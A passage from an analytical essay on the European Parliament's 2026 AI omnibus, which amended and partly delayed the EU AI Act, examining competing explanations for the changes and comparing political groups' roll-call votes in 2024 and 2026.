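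The two rapporteurs described the result differently. "We are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers in the June debate, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the vote. She promised less red tape and fewer reporting obligations. McNamara stressed legal certainty and said the omnibus extended certain timelines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture". His description is more accurate, because most of the Act's remaining provisions still began to apply on 2 August 2026.

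McNamara had been open to delay before he became rapporteur. In 2025, when the Commission was considering a pause for the rules on general-purpose models, he said that a delay was "acceptable" but that a long one would make the law lose momentum, Duball reported. Benifei, by contrast, saw common European rules in the liability dispute as a way to make life simpler for companies and consumers.

### How much the omnibus weakened the Act

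Critics have attacked the omnibus for opposite reasons. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Raposo believes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the omnibus failed to fix the Act's design. Standards meant to serve healthcare, policing and education at once may fit none of them, and few organisations are qualified to certify products under several laws. A company that could not comply in 2026 for lack of a standard may still be waiting for it in 2027. Raposo praised the nudifier ban, however, for closing a real gap.

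Critics on the left complain that too much changed. In July 2026 the Italian daily *il manifesto* said in a headline, reproduced in Zazoom's *Addio Ai Act l’omnibus del Parlamento europeo ha smantellato ogni protezione* (2026), that the omnibus had dismantled every protection. The newspaper called it a revision wanted by the European right. Civil society organisations, including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights, made a more careful case in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*. They accepted that nudifier apps cause severe harm, but warned that the ban on them should not distract from a deal that "delays safeguards, weakens transparency and creates new loopholes".

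The Act's existing bans remain, and the AI Office gained powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so the text of the law does not support the claim that every protection has gone. But calling the delay "cosmetic" understates its effect. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The start date for Annex III uses was postponed by sixteen months, and systems launched in that period can stay outside the requirements for years.

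### Competing explanations for the shift

Of the possible explanations, the Commission's own agenda has the strongest documentary support. In its 2025 work programme, the Commission planned to withdraw the liability directive and promised a digital simplification package. Before the election, von der Leyen had already pledged to cut reporting requirements. In October 2025 national leaders, meeting as the European Council, also called for further simplification, including of digital laws. The election may still have had an indirect effect, since the Commission needs Parliament's votes and may have planned with the new majorities in mind, but there is no direct evidence that it did so for AI.

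Former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi supplied much of the reasoning for the simplification drive in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness. He warned that excessive regulatory burdens could hold back European companies compared with those elsewhere. Niestadt cites the report alongside the Commission's plan to cut such burdens. Draghi gave the drive authority and a vocabulary, but he did not start it, since von der Leyen had made her pledge before his report appeared.

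Late standards best explain the new dates for high-risk systems. The law cites them, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Laura Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the national delays more important. Companies can show compliance without standards, which are voluntary, but the Act cannot work without authorities to enforce it. These problems would have arisen under any Parliament. They do not explain why the Commission wanted to relax the duties on staff training and registration, and they are unrelated to the liability directive.

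The evidence of US pressure consists mostly of accusations and a denial. Benifei and van Sparrentak both alleged that there was such pressure. Virkkunen denied it in an interview with the *Financial Times*, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*, and said that the Commission wanted to boost competitiveness by cutting red tape. Her denial is weak evidence because an official in her position would be unlikely to admit to yielding. But the two MEPs offered no specific evidence, and the simplification agenda predates Trump's return to office in January 2025.

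The evidence that industry lobbying influenced the law is clearer, but still limited. CCIA Europe, an association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the law contains both. But those dates were also the outer limits in the Commission's proposal, so the match is weak evidence of CCIA's influence. CCIA also asked for twelve extra months for marking AI content, and companies got four. Telecoms associations failed to get the start of the high-risk rules set a full year after the standards were ready, and SMEunited, which represents small businesses, failed to keep the link to standards, which the law dropped.

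Lobbying over products was more successful. In March 2026 several business organisations asked for AI requirements to move into sectoral laws. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also pushed for easier rules on industrial AI, while lawmakers from his coalition partner, the Social Democrats, urged German MEPs to resist, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*. The machinery change gave the businesses part of what they wanted. Pressure from industry and a national government can explain the change without the election, though a Parliament further to the right may have been more receptive.

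The election's effect on the liability directive depends largely on how Renew would have voted. The EPP, Renew, ECR and ID together held 406 of the 705 seats in May 2024. If Renew's members had shared Hahn's view and the EPP had mostly followed Schwab, the old Parliament could have rejected the directive too. If Renew had sided with S&D and the Greens, the EPP and the groups to its right would have needed the seats they gained in June 2024 to reject it. The Commission withdrew the proposal before the full Parliament could vote on it, so there is no roll-call record of Renew's position.

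## How the political groups voted on AI in 2024 and in 2026

The full Parliament held roll-call votes on the AI Act and the AI omnibus, but not on the liability directive. It voted twice on the omnibus, first on its negotiating position and then on the final deal with the Council.

The table gives each group's votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The figures for the AI Act and for June 2026 come from HowTheyVote.eu. The group figures for March 2026 are the author's count of the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026).

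| Group | AI Act, 13 March 2024 | Position on the omnibus, 26 March 2026 | Final omnibus, 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 4 / 21 / 4 | 9 / 25 / 3 | 8 / 31 / 2 |
| Greens/EFA | 58 / 6 / 0 | 38 / 7 / 3 | 35 / 2 / 9 |
| S&D | 129 / 0 / 1 | 101 / 2 / 3 | 114 / 4 / 11 |
| Renew | 80 / 2 / 7 | 57 / 0 / 12 | 57 / 0 / 11 |
| EPP | 153 / 1 / 4 | 167 / 0 / 0 | 167 / 0 / 1 |
| ECR | 38 / 8 / 13 | 74 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 / 62 |
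| ID | 41 / 1 / 11 | – | – |
| PfE | – | 83 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 51 |
| ESN | – | 25 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 22 |
| Non-attached | 20 / 7 / 9 | 15 / 11 / 0 | 9 / 14 / 5 |
| Total | 523 / 46 / 49 | 569 / 45 / 23 | 423 / 57 / 174 |
| Share in favour | 84.6% | 89.3% | 64.7% |

Most far-right members who voted on the AI Act supported it. ID backed it at a higher rate (77 per cent) than ECR (64 per cent), and The Left was the only group in which a majority voted against it. A larger far right would therefore not necessarily make Parliament hostile to the Act.

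In March 2026, the new Parliament's position on the omnibus won even broader support than the Act had won in the old Parliament. Support in the new Parliament then fell by almost 25 percentage points in less than three months, with no election in between.

### Why support fell between March and June 2026

The whole fall in support came from the groups to the right of the EPP. ECR, PfE and ESN cast 182 votes for Parliament's position in March and 33 for the final deal. Votes in favour from all other members rose slightly, from 387 to 390.

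The text had moved away from what the right wanted, because Parliament's negotiators had given up much of the relief for regulated products that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) listed in the March position.

ECR had been dissatisfied even with the March version. IMCO and LIBE adopted it on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. In the ECR Group's statement that day, *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, its negotiator Piotr Müller called the text "a step forward, but only a partial one". He wanted to remove duties that companies could not carry out in practice and leave more room for research, and he promised to seek changes in the full Parliament.

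ECR and PfE tabled those changes on 26 March and lost every vote on them. Most of their amendments received between 189 and 220 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026). One PfE amendment would have let smaller companies meet some of the high-risk requirements in a simplified way if they trained their AI on computers in the EU. MEPs voted separately on the simplification, which got 206 votes, and the condition, which got only 112, so many members who wanted lighter rules did not want to reserve them for AI trained in Europe. All voting members of ECR and PfE then supported the text as a whole.

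In June, ECR again tabled amendments, which Pisonero Hernández described in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*. The group wanted to exempt research, testing and development before an AI system goes on the market, and to classify systems as high-risk only if they have a genuine safety function. MEPs never voted on these amendments because a majority backed the compromise.

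Müller said in the debate that ECR would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development, Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. PfE, ESN and Renew made the same complaint, but 57 of Renew's 68 voting members still supported the deal, perhaps partly because Renew's Michael McNamara had negotiated it.

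PfE also moved to reject the deal, but its motion failed by 135 votes to 468, with 51 abstentions. ECR, PfE and ESN together had 174 members taking part in the final vote, so many members of even these three groups probably did not support the motion.

Abstaining carried little risk, because 338 members of the EPP, S&D and Renew voted in favour, more than half of all members voting. If all 174 abstainers had voted against, the law would still have passed by 423 to 231. ECR and PfE members could therefore object to the deal without causing the high-risk rules to start on 2 August. The committee vote had given little indication of how many would object. The committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

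### French abstentions and other national differences

French MEPs accounted for 57 of the 174 abstentions on the omnibus. Only 7 of the 73 French MEPs who voted supported it, whereas 65 of the 73 who voted on the AI Act had supported that law. German support hardly changed, at 72 per cent in 2024 and 73 per cent in 2026.

Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reported that the French members of Renew and the French Socialists largely abstained, while PfE refused to support the compromise. S&D and Renew had only 11 abstainers each, so most of the French abstentions came from other groups, probably mainly from National Rally.

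Some French members of the centre groups had doubts before negotiators reached the final deal. Twelve Renew members, nearly all of them French, abstained on Parliament's position in March. Three French Socialists, Christophe Clergeau, Murielle Laurent and Chloé Ridel, voted for it but later recorded that they had intended to abstain. The concessions Parliament's negotiators made in May can explain why ECR and PfE withdrew their support, but not these earlier doubts.

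ECR and PfE were also divided by country. ECR's Swedish members must have backed the deal in June, because all 21 Swedish MEPs voted, none abstained and nobody in ECR voted against. Of the 19 Czech members who voted, 17 were in favour, probably including most of the members from ANO, a PfE party.

### What a vote for the omnibus meant

The AI Act, which Parliament voted on in 2024, placed new duties on companies. Members who voted in favour in 2026 supported postponing some of those duties, but also banning nudifier apps. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) linked the ban to public anger. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

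The Greens and The Left both said in the debate that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the AI Act, but both welcomed the ban. In the vote, 35 of the 46 Greens taking part supported the omnibus, while 31 of the 41 members from The Left opposed it. The Greens' support is therefore weak evidence that they wanted the delay.

The drop from 523 votes to 423 is a poor measure of declining support for AI regulation. Many of the abstainers wanted looser rules than the omnibus offered, while The Left, which cast more than half of the votes against, wanted to keep the Act's protections unchanged. Negotiators had settled most disputes before the final vote, and MEPs had to accept or reject the result as a package.

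### What the new seat shares alone would have changed

The table estimates how the MEPs of 2026 would have voted on the AI Act if each group had kept its 2024 level of support, which is one way to isolate the election's direct effect. The author's calculation multiplies the share of each group's voting members who backed the Act by the number of its members who voted in June 2026. PfE and ESN did not exist in March 2024, so the calculation uses ID's rate for both.

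| Group | Support for the AI Act, 2024 | Members voting, June 2026 | Expected votes for the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 13.8% | 41 | 6 |
| Greens/EFA | 90.6% | 46 | 42 |
| S&D | 99.2% | 129 | 128 |
| Renew | 89.9% | 68 | 61 |
| EPP | 96.8% | 168 | 163 |
| ECR | 64.4% | 75 | 48 |
| PfE | 77.4% (ID) | 77 | 60 |
| ESN | 77.4% (ID) | 22 | 17 |
| Non-attached | 55.6% | 28 | 16 |
| Total | | 654 | about 540 |

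The new seat shares alone would have reduced support for the Act from 84.6 per cent in 2024 to 82.5 per cent, or about 540 of 654 members. (The rounded figures add up to 541.)

The assumption that groups kept their views is the weak point. Several PfE parties were not in ID in March 2024, so ID's record is only a rough guide to PfE. The AfD was in ID then, but its rate may have differed from the group's overall rate. Any of these parties may also have turned against AI regulation since then.

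Even if no member of ECR, PfE or ESN had supported the Act, and all other groups had voted as they did in 2024, about 415 members would have backed it, or 63 per cent. The Act would have been at risk of rejection only if the centre groups had also withdrawn their support.

This holds for the text the old Parliament had negotiated. The calculation cannot show whether the new Parliament would have written the same Act, because stronger right-wing groups could have changed it long before the final vote.

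### The EPP's other possible majority

The EPP, ECR, PfE and ESN had 342 of the 654 members who voted in June 2026, a majority they would have lost if 15 of their members had changed sides.

The EPP had already used this majority on another simplification law, the November 2025 cuts to companies' sustainability obligations. Politico expected the vote to set "a precedent for future lawmaking" (*EU conservatives vote with far right to approve cuts to green rules*, 2025). At the same session, however, the EPP voted with the other pro-European parties for the EU's 2040 climate target, according to Table.Media's *Green Deal* (2025).

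The EPP used the same partners on the day of the first omnibus vote on AI. On 26 March 2026 MEPs voted by 389 to 206, with 32 abstentions, to open negotiations on the Return Regulation, which concerns the return of people staying in the EU illegally. By the author's count, the EPP and the three groups to its right supplied 347 of the votes in favour. Excluding abstentions, most S&D and Renew members voted against, as did six EPP members.

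The EPP chose differently on AI a short time later. No ECR or PfE amendment got more than 220 votes, and ECR, PfE and ESN alone had 184 members voting on the final text that day. The EPP's 167 members cannot have supported these amendments as a group, because the amendments would then have passed. MEPs also voted 444 to 176 to keep the registration duty for systems that providers consider not to be high-risk, and this majority needed many EPP votes.

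The wider voting record shows the same pattern. EUmatrix's *Plenary Voting Analysis* compared the positions of the EPP, S&D and PfE in roll-call votes from the start of the term to March 2026. The EPP and S&D outvoted PfE in 56.6 per cent of the votes, all three agreed in 23.6 per cent, and the EPP sided with PfE against S&D in 14.7 per cent. These figures count minor amendments and major laws equally, so they may understate how much the right-wing majority matters.

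Technology can also divide the EPP from the groups to its right. When MEPs voted on rules for detecting child sexual abuse material online, PfE and ECR joined the Greens in supporting an amendment that would have explicitly banned weakening end-to-end encryption. The EPP and S&D opposed it, and it failed by 270 votes to 325. Alexandre de Streel had expected this kind of split after the election.

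### Whether the alternative affected the AI talks

The strongest claim that the right majority influenced the omnibus concerns the negotiations with the Council. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) reported that talks broke down on 28 April 2026 after 12 hours. The main dispute was over Parliament's demand to move all the product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B.

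The Greens/EFA group said in *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* that the EPP and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had found a far-right majority to hold up the deal, on orders from German chancellor Friedrich Merz and Ursula von der Leyen. It said Virkkunen had proposed a two-week pause after the EPP's rapporteur had delayed for hours. Kim van Sparrentak called this a "German EPP coup together with the far right".

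This account comes from one side of the dispute, and trilogues have no roll calls to check it against. It also leaves out that most S&D members who voted in March, and most Greens, had supported the position the EPP was now defending, though they may have accepted the product changes to get the whole text passed. Van Sparrentak's colleague Markéta Gregorová blamed "part of Renew" as well as the EPP for putting industry's interests first. The EPP could therefore have found support outside the far right.

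According to *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, many reports discussed whether an "alternative majority" would pass the changes before the August deadline. If the EPP's negotiating partners believed it might, the threat could have strengthened the EPP's bargaining position even without a vote.

But a majority in Parliament could not force the Council to agree. Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary opposed moving the product laws, according to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*. The EPP also needed a deal before the August deadline. On 30 April, Markus Richter, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, suggested a compromise that would move the industrial rules to Section B and leave the rest in Section A.

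The 7 May deal, which moved only machinery, was close to Richter's suggestion. The German government's position therefore explains the result at least as well as the threat of a right-wing majority does. The EPP accepted the deal and passed it with S&D and Renew, while most of the members who could have given the EPP another majority abstained.
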